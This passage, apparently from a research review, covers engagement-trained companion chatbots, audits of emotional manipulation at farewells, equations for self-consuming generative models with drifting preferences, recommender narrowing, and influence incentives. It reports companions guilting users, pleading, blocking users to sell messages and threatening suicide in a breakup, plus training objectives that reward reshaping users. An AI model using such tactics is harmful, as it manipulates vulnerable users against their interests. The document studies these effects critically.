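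The simplest labels counted a reply as a success if the user answered it, and a stricter version required two further messages from the user. If Lena and the captain exchange ten messages each and she then closes the app, the stricter version counts his first eight replies as engaging but not his last two, whatever he said in them. Another scheme marked a reply as bad if the user asked for a different one, and another used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

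At each turn the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Drafting 16 lengthened conversations by a further 14% but took four times as much computing. It also risked slowing the app down, and one added second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. The same reward model scored replies for all users. Its input was the last few hundred words of the conversation, so the selected reply could suit the moment, but the model stored nothing specific to Lena.

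Irvine and colleagues evaluated the system with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. To measure conversation length, they usually compared groups of new and existing users over about twelve hours. To measure retention, they assigned at least 10,000 new users to each version and followed them for 30 days.

The paper's abstract puts the increase in conversation length at up to 70%. The largest gain in the results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a differently trained chatbot. With the original chatbot, the best figure is 51%. The paper is also unfinished in places, with placeholders where some numbers belong. The retention result is better documented, and it comes from a single test of three reward models against no reward model at all:

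| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% gain means 13.

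The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 12% and 30% is probably real, but the difference between 25% and 30% may be chance. Longer conversations may not bring people back because a reply can prolong a conversation by being provoking or incomplete, while a user who doesn't ask for a different reply is at least content with the one they got. An operator that tunes only for long sessions could therefore be losing customers.

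Star ratings, the nearest thing to stated approval, were a poor guide to engagement. Users gave the top rating 84% of the time, which left little to learn from. A reward model trained to predict top ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error twice that size. Training it to avoid the lowest ratings produced gains of 9 to 10%.

Nie and colleagues have since published a comparable account of Meta's characters. Unlike Chai, Meta trained mainly on annotators' choices, but it still judged each version by engagement. Most of what is known about other companion apps comes from outsiders who tested them or interviewed their users. Linthicum notes that the platforms hold the real-world data researchers need and calls for partnerships to share it.

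### Starting conversations and ending them

A companion can take the initiative within a conversation or between conversations. Chen and Hiniker found that companions ended nearly every turn with a question. When one participant said his companion had made him feel better, a natural place to stop, it asked him to describe the feeling. If questions like this draw more answers, a reward model trained on labels like Chai's will favour them.

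A companion can send notifications between conversations. One participant was visiting her boyfriend when her companion messaged to ask where she was and why she was with someone else. Assistants are starting to act unprompted too. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Messages like these make engagement harder to interpret. If Lena opens the app because the captain asked where she had been, the app records a return visit, although she might not have come back without the message.

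Many users say goodbye before leaving, which gives the app a chance to respond. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewell phrases in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app. In the longest conversations, the share was over half.

The researchers tested how companions respond to goodbyes by holding 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". It exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, a teaser or role-played restraint. They found none on Flourish, whose operator is a public benefit corporation. On the other five apps, they found it in 37.4% of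 replies: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai.

The 37.4% is a share of goodbyes, not of all conversations. If 12 in 100 conversations include a goodbye, a user would get one of these replies in about 4 of every 100 conversations. The test conversations were also short and started from a new account or a fresh chat, so the companions had little chance to learn what would keep a particular person talking.

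The audit cannot show why the companions behaved this way. De Freitas and colleagues suspect a business motive, since the five apps earn money from continued use. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers chose popular characters, and a character written as clingy will say goodbye in a clingy way. A language model trained on many novels can also write such a scene unprompted. Reward models could also be a cause. Under Chai's labels, a polite farewell counts as a failure because the user leaves, while a reply that draws one more message may count as a success. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of this behaviour among the five apps. Its system may have changed since 2023, but the result makes it unlikely that engagement training is the whole explanation.

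De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work on people. They paid 1,161 US adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then told them to say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further time |
|---|---|---|
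| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Protests at not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complains that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain farewell, and enjoyment explained none of the increase. The promise of one more thing kept people by making them curious. Under every tactic, some of the extra messages came from people who were angry and told Jessie off. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the user had written again. In 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user answered politely, sometimes comforting Jessie. An app that measures engagement by counting messages would include all of these replies.

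The effect is small in absolute terms, at most about 80 extra seconds. Participants had also been told to say goodbye, so some may not have minded staying. In a final experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, so an operator that uses them to prolong conversations may lose customers.

The pull may be different for people with a long-standing companion. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a companion that acts distressed appeals to the user's wish to care for others. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be in need. The experiment with Jessie lends this argument little support, since the pleading reply had the weakest effect and guilt explained none of the results. But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas predicts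 that the effect grows with attachment.

Several cases in Chen and Hiniker's interviews fit the argument. One participant's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another participant decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When the woman with the character from the book tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. She told the researchers she is now afraid to try an AI relationship again.

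Sometimes the drama also made money for the operator. One participant's companion would block her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold on tightly to their users". Their interviews show that the behaviour occurs on many platforms, but users can't know whether anyone designed it. The study also can't show how common the behaviour is, because it had 16 participants, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships.

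### Generated feeds and feeds that take instructions

A feed can show AI-generated items that were not made for the person watching. Meta's Vibes, which opened in September 2025, is a stream of short AI-generated videos. Users make a clip from a written prompt or rework someone else's, and a recommender chooses which clips each viewer sees, so one clip can reach any number of people. OpenAI's Sora app, launched the same month, also combined a video generator with a social feed, and it let users adjust the feed with written instructions. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app.

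In October 2026, Facebook began accepting written instructions for its main feed and for Reels, its short videos. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a chatbot prompt that lets users add or remove interests. MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026) likewise presents the feature as a way to direct the ranking algorithms. The instructions change which posts the feed selects but don't alter the posts.

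They do give the system a preference signal that feeds have mostly lacked, a wish in the user's own words, but that wish may conflict with what the user does. If Lena asks for fewer shipwreck videos and then watches the next one to the end, the operator has to decide which signal counts for more. Peng and colleagues found that written wishes can be inaccurate, but Lena may also have watched the video in a lapse of self-control.

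The important difference for the feedback loop is that a viewer's reaction can change the content of the next item when a model generates for one person. On a feed like Vibes, the reaction affects which clips the viewer sees next. It can affect what gets made only indirectly, as people notice which clips do well.

Companion apps already generate conversation for individual users at scale. De Freitas gives user counts of 28 million for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai, 2.5 million for Replika, and more than 660 million for XiaoIce, a Chinese companion. Some of these figures count active users and others count total users, so they show rough size but can't be used to rank the apps. Some companions also send pictures of themselves, but systems that generate images from a viewer's past ratings alone, such as REBECA and PAT, are still research projects.

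### Who uses companions, and what they say about them

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran the largest recent survey of young people. They questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*). Of these, 82% had used AI to find information, 68% to get advice and 33% as a companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that almost half of the Australians who used AI as a companion rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of the Poles. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common.

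Other surveys give quite different figures, largely because they ask about different things:

| Survey | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Aged 15–22, 16 countries | 33% have used AI as a companion |
| Young Life, 2026 | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | More than a third have an AI companion |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Aged 13–17, United States | 72% have tried an AI companion, 52% use one at least a few times a month and 13% daily |

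Young Life is a Christian youth organisation. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that most of the young people with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. The Common Sense Media figures, which De Freitas cites, come from a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers. 72% had tried a companion at least once, but only 13% talked to one every day, so estimates of use depend heavily on which of these a survey counts. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) finds that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

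Users report benefits from companions. In the Common Sense Media survey, 18% of teenagers had used companions to practise social interactions and 12% for emotional or mental health support. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own life, and another in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, felt that his companion understood him when his family didn't, and considered it worth the $40 he paid. De Freitas also reviews experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger.

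Many of the same users have complaints. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, summarising the Common Sense Media survey, reports that one in three teenage users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed Americans about chatbots in general. Among users, 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Most were still positive about their own use, and some said a chatbot had given them better advice than friends or family might have.

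In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier. Gault quotes the researchers' caution that lonely people may turn to AI, that AI may affect their social lives, or that something else may explain both. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It did find that few young people had an AI companion but no friends, since about 93% of all the young people surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person.

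## Predicting what happens when the model retrains on its users' choices

When a developer retrains a model on the outputs that users picked, the next version produces more of what they picked, and users then choose from those outputs. Researchers call a generative model that learns from its own output "self-consuming". Several groups have written equations that describe how such a model's output changes when users do the selecting. The newest equations also describe how users' preferences change.

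### Selection with fixed preferences

Image generators such as Midjourney show four versions of a picture, and the user asks for a larger copy of the best one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what follows if developers train each new model on those larger copies. In their equations, the model produces *K* outputs and the user picks output *x*<sub>k</sub> with probability

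$$P(x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

where *r*(*x*) is how much the user likes *x*. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer trains a new model on the picks alone and repeats the process. Nobody fits a reward model, and the rejected outputs play no part in training.

The loop still raises the reward in every round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e<sup>r</sup> across the model's outputs grows each time by at least

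$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where Var is the variance among the current outputs and *r*<sub>*</sub> is the highest reward any of them can earn. The growth stops only when the user likes everything the model produces equally well. If the first model had any real chance of producing the user's favourites, those favourites end up as its entire output.

When users choose among many outputs, each round multiplies an output's probability by e<sup>r</sup> and rescales the total to 100%, so after *t* rounds the factor is e<sup>tr</sup>. The formula for adjusting a language model while it generates had the same form, with e<sup>r/β</sup> as the factor. Ferbach and colleagues point out that *t* rounds of selection are therefore equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/*t*. In RLHF, β sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Developers normally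 choose β once, but in the retraining loop it shrinks every round, so the penalty weakens.

They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier as the simulated user. When this user liked airplanes, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the user liked any image that the classifier recognised with confidence. The mix of classes still grew steadily more uneven, because the classifier assigns higher confidence to some classes than others. By the same logic, if Lena cared only about good writing and the model happened to write best about shipwrecks, shipwrecks would replace every other subject.

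Developers can counter this by mixing reference data, which come from outside the loop, into each round of retraining. In another test, where real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward rose a little before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the output stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if those data make up more than 1 − 1/*K* of the total, which is 75% when users choose among four pictures.

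In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) allow users to differ from one another and to choose inconsistently. They prove that above the same threshold, the loop settles at the same outcome from any starting point. Without reference data it still settles, but a small difference in preferences can change the outcome. Two styles both survive if users like them exactly equally, but if users like one even slightly more, it eventually takes over.

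Some picks may not reflect what users like. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to make misleading choices on a rival's platform. They prove that the average reward keeps rising as long as the false picks still tend to favour outputs that genuine users like. If the false picks tend to favour outputs that genuine users dislike, the reward is no longer guaranteed to rise. In their test on CIFAR-10, attackers reversed a carefully chosen 20% of comparisons, and the model came to produce mostly horses, ships and trucks, the classes that simulated users liked least. Reversing 20% at random did much less damage. Adding real photographs moved the output closer to the mix of classes in those photographs, which still differed from the mix that users preferred.

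The same mathematics applies if the app misreads Lena, even though no one has been hired to sabotage her private loop. If she replies most when the captain annoys her, and the app counts replies as approval, retraining will favour the behaviour she dislikes.

### Letting the user's preferences move

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add a second equation, in which the user's preference moves towards whatever the model shows. The model's update is

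$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

and the user's is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,w_t + \gamma\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

The symbols have these meanings, with values for a small example in which the model writes in just two styles, A and B:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) | Share of output *x* in what the model produces at round *t* | 50% A and 50% B at the start |
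| *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) | Share of *x* in the reference data | No reference data |
| η | Share of the training data that comes from users' picks | 1 |
| φ(*x*) | Features of *x*, as a list of numbers of length 1 | (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B |
| *w*<sub>t</sub> | The user's preference, with one weight per feature | (0.6, 0.4) at the start |
| φ̄(*p*) | Average features of everything the model produces | (share of A, share of B) |
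| γ | Drift rate, the fraction of the gap that the preference closes each round | 0.1 |
| *H*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) | Factor by which users' selection multiplies the share of *x* | Given by the formula below |

The reward for an output is *w*<sub>t</sub>·φ(*x*), the weighted sum of its features, as in the earlier example of Lena's taste for sadness and advice. When users choose from a very large set, the selection factor is

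$$H_t(x) = \frac{e^{\tau\, w_t\cdot\varphi(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{\tau\, w_t\cdot\varphi(z)} \text{ over the model's outputs } z}$$

where τ is choice sharpness. At τ = 0 users pick at random, and at high values they nearly always pick the output with the highest reward. The example uses τ = 1. (Wei and colleagues also stop *w* from growing longer than 1, which never happens here.)

In the first round, A's reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Since e<sup>0.6</sup> is 1.822, e<sup>0.4</sup> is 1.492 and their average is 1.657, A's share becomes 0.5 × 1.822/1.657, or about 55%. The user's preference for A then becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.595. It falls slightly because the model is still showing a more even mix than the user wants.

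The table continues the calculation and repeats it with a drift rate of zero:

| Round | A's share, with drift | Preference for A, with drift | A's share, without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.600 | 50% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 0.595 | 55.0% |
| 2 | 59.6% | 0.595 | 59.9% |
| 3 | 64.1% | 0.600 | 64.6% |
| 5 | 73.0% | 0.621 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 92.8% | 0.720 | 88.1% |
| 15 | 99.5% | 0.827 | 95.3% |
| 20 | 99.98% | 0.897 | 98.2% |

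Nearly all the narrowing happens without any change in the user. Drift slows the narrowing slightly for the first five rounds, then speeds it up from the sixth, once the model's output leans towards A more heavily than the user does.

After 20 rounds, the two users look almost identical in the app's data, but their tastes differ. Given one story in each style, the user whose taste never moved would still pick B 45 times in 100, although the model now offers B in only 2 stories out of 100. The user whose taste drifted would pick B about 31 times in 100. If the developer reset the model to equal shares, A's share would rise in one round to 55% for the first user and 69% for the second, because resetting the model doesn't undo the change in the second user's taste.

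Drift can also change which style wins. Suppose the same user, who mildly prefers A, starts with a model that produces 90% B. If the user's preference is fixed, A's share passes 50% in the eleventh round and A eventually takes over, as Ferbach and colleagues' theorem implies. With a drift rate of 0.1, exposure to B weakens the preference for A faster than selection can increase A's share. By the third round the user prefers B, and after ten rounds the model produces 97% B. A developer who looked only at the final state would see a satisfied user who clearly prefers B.

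### Lock-in, and how much reference data prevents it

In the first version of the example, output and preference both end at A and keep each other there, a state of lock-in. Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the loop can lock in to any distinct output. If the model can produce a thousand kinds of story, the loop could end at any one of them, depending on the starting conditions. An even mix can also persist if the user likes everything in it equally, but in the two-style example any small change moves it towards one style or the other.

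The lock-in theorem gives conditions under which one output is certain to win. No other output may have the same features, because the user would then be indifferent between the two. The user's preference must start close to the winner's features, and the winner must already make up most of what the model produces. How close depends on the reward gap, which is the winner's smallest lead over any rival if the user's preference matched the winner completely. In the two-style example, the gap is 1, and the conditions require a preference for A of at least 0.82 and a share for A above 87.5%. When the conditions hold, the combined share of all other outputs shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round.

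These conditions are strict, and the example does not meet them until the fifteenth round, when A's share is already 99.5%. The theorem therefore proves lock-in only for a loop that is already nearly locked in. The evidence for lock-in from an even start comes from calculations and simulations.

Reference data can remove the dependence on starting conditions. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop has exactly one end point, which it reaches from anywhere, if

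$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1,\qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}\left(2+e^{2\tau}\right),\qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

Here *L*<sub>p</sub> limits how much a difference in the model's current output can affect the next round, and *L*<sub>w</sub> does the same for a difference in preference. When the condition holds, any two loops with the same settings move closer together every round, so they converge to the same state regardless of how they began.

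The condition requires a very large share of reference data. With τ = 1, users' picks may make up at most 0.28% of the training data, and even if users chose almost at random, the limit would be about 17%. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, because the proof allows for the worst case at every step. Direct calculation for the two-style example shows that evenly mixed reference data guarantee a single end point, at 50% A, once they make up more than one third of the training data. At one fifth, there are two end points, and a user ends at 81% of whichever style they leaned towards at the start.

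Wei and colleagues also ran the loop with a real image generator and a simulated user. In each round, the generator made 10,000 images in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the simulated user's choices narrowed them to 5,000, and the researchers retrained the generator on the result. When the user initially preferred only airplanes and there was no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. With either initial preference, all ten classes kept close to equal shares when 90% of the training data were real photographs, evenly divided among the classes. GPT-2, a small language model, behaved similarly with news topics, and sport exceeded 90% of its output by the tenth round.

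The experiment confirms that selection can come to dominate a real generator's output, but it provides little evidence about changing preferences. The drift rate was 0.01, so in 20 rounds the simulated user could move at most 18% of the way towards what the generator showed. The increase in airplanes is therefore mostly the effect that Ferbach and colleagues had already found with fixed preferences. Raising the drift rate to 0.3 slowed this increase, because the early images were evenly mixed and initially diluted the user's preference.

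Wei and colleagues present the runs with 90% reference data as consistent with a single end point, and the two generators did produce similar images. But the two simulated users had kept at least 82% of their original preferences, so one still wanted airplanes and the other cats. At the choice sharpness used, 5, the theorem applies only if picks make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data, so the near-equal shares are an experimental result without a proof.

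### Whoever chooses the reference data chooses the end point

At an end point nothing changes from one round to the next, so *w*<sub>t+1</sub> equals *w*<sub>t</sub>. Calling that value *w*\*, and the model's final output *p*\*, the second equation becomes

$$w^* = (1-\gamma)\,w^* + \gamma\,\bar{\varphi}(p^*) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^* = \bar{\varphi}(p^*)$$

The user ends up wanting exactly the average of what the model shows. The drift rate cancels out, so it affects how quickly the user reaches this end point but not where it is. If there is only one end point, the user's original preference doesn't affect it either, and it depends only on the reference data, their share of the total, and how users choose.

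In the two-style example, suppose half the training data are reference data and the operator makes 80% of those B. The loop and the user's taste both settle at about 87% B, although the user began by preferring A. If the reference data instead matched the user's original taste, with 60% A, the loop would settle at about 67% A, because selection exaggerates any imbalance in the mix.

Wei and colleagues use this in an algorithm that finds the cheapest reference data that will keep chosen kinds of output above a minimum share. In one test, the target was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each above 8% for a user who preferred airplanes. The algorithm devoted 97% of the reference data to those four classes. When this reference data made up a third of the training data, each of the four classes accounted for between 8.4% and 11.3% of the output after 20 rounds. Evenly divided reference data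 left all four below 8%, even when it made up half of the training data.

The researchers acknowledge that an operator could use the same method to filter out particular content. The mathematics is the same whether the operator wants to protect minority tastes or promote whatever is cheapest to produce. Reference data make the outcome predictable and also give the operator more control over it.

### What the equations assume about people

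Wei and colleagues assume that people's preferences drift towards what they see, without deriving this or estimating it from their own data. They cite experiments in which AI writing tools shifted people's opinions and style, but these experiments don't establish that a person's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the average of what they see.

The most obvious omission is boredom. Lena might like her fiftieth shipwreck story less than her fifth. We can represent this in the two-style example by reversing the drift, so that in each round the preference moves a tenth of the way towards the mirror image of the model's output, favouring whichever style is rarer. A's share then climbs to 66% in the sixth round, falls to about 42% by the twentieth, and settles towards 50% in ever smaller swings. Changing only the direction of the drift is enough to stop the loop from locking in at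 nearly 100%. Wei and colleagues consider other responses, including one that levels off when the gap between preference and output is large, but in all of them the user moves towards what the model shows.

The equations also leave out users' requests. They assume users can only choose from what the model offers, so users can rarely choose a style that has fallen to 2% of the output. But Lena can type "tell me something funny", which could bring a rare style back into the training data if the model can still write in it.

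A single vector *w* represents all users, as if they shared one taste and one model. Wei and colleagues sketch an extension with several groups but leave the study of its behaviour for later work. A personalised system may instead run a separate retraining loop for each user, which changes the prediction.

If 60 of 100 users start with the preference (0.6, 0.4) and the other 40 with (0.4, 0.6), a model in a shared loop without reference data ends up producing only A, and the 40 users who preferred B gradually come to prefer A. In separate loops, 60 users end up with only A and 40 with only B. Nobody loses their original preference, and the population stays varied, but each user's choice is as narrow as in the shared loop. An operator would have to measure variety separately for each user to detect this narrowing, because the outputs as a whole would still be a 60–40 mix.

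Separate loops also have less data, so a user's loop can narrow by chance alone. The equations leave out this risk because they describe averages over unlimited choices. Suppose the app retrains Lena's model on 20 picks at a time and she likes both styles equally. One style will happen to be slightly more common in the first batch, the next model will start from that imbalance, and nothing corrects it. After 20 rounds, the probability that two of her stories differ in style will have fallen from 50% to about 18% on average.

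### Comparison with recommenders

Researchers had studied drifting preferences in recommender systems before they applied the idea to generative models. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a user who chooses nothing and simply reacts to items from a fixed catalogue. If *q* represents the features of the item shown, the user's preference changes by

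$$w_{t+1} \propto w_t + s\,(w_t\cdot q)\,q$$

where *w*<sub>t</sub>·*q* is how much the user likes the item, *s* is the user's sensitivity, and the sign ∝ means that the result is rescaled to length 1. A liked item pulls the preference towards itself, and a disliked one pushes it away. In Wei and colleagues' equation, by contrast, everything the model shows pulls, whether the user likes it or not. This is a substantial difference, because a user who dislikes B could never be worn down into preferring it under Dean and Morgenstern's rule.

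Even a mild liking can become strong if the recommender keeps showing the item. Suppose a user's liking for an item is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and *s* is 0.1. After the recommender has shown the item 20 times, the liking is 0.81. A recommender can therefore earn high ratings by repeating any item the user slightly likes, while learning almost nothing about the user. An objective based on ratings may thus reward changing users' tastes as much as matching them. If each user receives the item closest to their tastes from a limited catalogue, groups of users with different tastes converge on the same items, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

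A recommender can aim to leave the user's preference where it was. Always showing the nearest match fails, because the preference moves to that item. Drawing at random from several items around the user's taste can work, because their effects on the preference balance out. This requires a catalogue with suitable items on different sides of the user's taste, and a user who becomes less sensitive to recommendations over time.

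Under this rule, an item that exactly matched the user's taste would cause no drift. Few catalogues contain such an item, but a generative model might be able to make one. Close personalisation could then reduce drift, unless the developer also retrained the model on the user's picks, since selection would push the output past the match. But a fixed catalogue still contains its other items however far a user's taste narrows, whereas a self-consuming model can lose the ability to produce them.

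**RecLoop.** In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a simulation, RecLoop, to test whether newer recommenders narrow what people see. Their generative recommenders choose from existing products and don't create new ones. The simulated users were language-model agents, each with a profile based on a real person's Amazon reviews. About 4,900 agents shopped for office products and 19,400 for toys. In each of 15 cycles, every agent picked one of five products, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on those picks. The agents revised their profiles every five cycles, so their stated tastes could change.

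The table compares two traditional recommenders with two generative ones. Overlap is the number of products on both users' lists divided by the number on either list, averaged over pairs of users. Concentration is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products appear equally often and close to 1 when a few products take nearly all the places.

| Recommender | Overlap after 15 cycles, office products | Overlap after 15 cycles, toys | Concentration on toys, first and last cycle |
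|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (traditional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598, 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (traditional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569, 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933, 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903, 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally resist narrowing better than traditional ones. This is clear for office products, where the lists shown to users of generative recommenders overlapped least. The variety of product categories each user saw also tended to fall more slowly with generative recommenders. The results for toys are less clear, because OneRec's users had the most similar lists by the end. Both generative systems also concentrated on fewer toys than the traditional ones did, largely because they had done so from the first cycle. Concentration rose for all four recommenders on both sets of products.

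A generative recommender can also narrow internally before the change is visible in its lists. TIGER describes each product with a sequence of codes, from broad to specific. Over the 15 cycles for office products, the variety of its broadest codes fell by 54%, but that of its most specific codes by only 13%. The ten most common broad codes rose from 27% to 87% of recommendations. TIGER was still recommending different products, but from far fewer regions of the catalogue. Larger models kept more regions in use. For toys, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters still used 129 of 256 broad codes at the end, compared with 63 for a version with half a billion.

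RecLoop records what the agents saw but not how far their preferences moved, so unlike the two-style example, it can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of changing tastes. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once and didn't compare the agents' choices with real shoppers' choices. They therefore present the results as a comparison between recommenders under identical conditions, and caution against using them to estimate how much real people's feeds would narrow.

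## Checking whether the training objective rewards changing the user

In the retraining loop, the user's preference drifts towards whatever the model produces, but this is a side effect that the training objective does not reward. Each round favours the outputs the user likes at that moment, and the developer would run it the same way if the user's taste were fixed.

The training objective can reward changing the user if the developer also rewards the model for the user's later reactions. Suppose the companion app trained the captain to collect as many hearts from Lena as possible over a year. A captain who spent January making her easier to please might have more hearts by December than one who gave her what she already wanted. The objective would then have an influence incentive, meaning that changing the user earns more reward than serving them as they are.

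An assessor can tell the two apart by asking whether training would still favour the same outputs if they had no effect on how the user reacts later. If it would, any change in the user is a side effect. Both can do harm, but an influence incentive carries an extra danger because more effective training makes the model better at changing people.

### From Russell's argument to a test

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A feed trained to maximise clicks can show people what they already like to click on, or turn them into people whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so making users more extreme would help the feed get more clicks. Computing's *Social media* reports that he said in his BBC Reith Lectures that such an algorithm learns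 to modify the user's mind to maximise its reward. Russell (2022) is more cautious in *If We Succeed*, where he writes that a machine may gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda already do.

This argument is about what an objective rewards, and it doesn't establish that any real feed has behaved this way. A feed could learn to change its users only if its items did change them, the changed users clicked more, and training gave earlier items credit for later clicks. A recommender that scores each item only on whether it was clicked doesn't meet the last condition.

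In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that a developer can meet that condition by accident. They call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would raise the learner's score but the learner acts as if it wouldn't. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even when the reward stays the same.

One test is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next turn. Always defecting scores −0.5 per turn, and always cooperating scores 0. The learner is trained to maximise only its score on the current turn, so it should defect. Cooperating stands for giving up some reward now to get more later, for example by making a user easier to please.

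Simple learners almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Learners that had cooperated on the previous turn had higher scores when the replacement step compared scores, so they tended to be kept. One common algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes cooperated even without the replacement step.

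Companies do something similar when they run several versions of a chatbot, as Chai did, and keep the one with the best retention. This could favour versions that slowly change users, an effect that the reward for individual replies doesn't measure.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic. Users' interests were therefore certain to drift, and the simulation tested whether the training method would increase that drift. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that tests on a weak system may miss an incentive that would affect a stronger one.

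They tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier actions. For a companion app, this would mean passing Lena between competing versions of the captain. The method worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to calculate when influencing a person increases a system's reward. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts repeatedly. The standard model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each step. In the extended model, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward also depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which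 the system's actions can change. This state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including beliefs and emotions, so a change in θ is not always a preference shift.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Showing him the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. He scores the two actions differently in each state:

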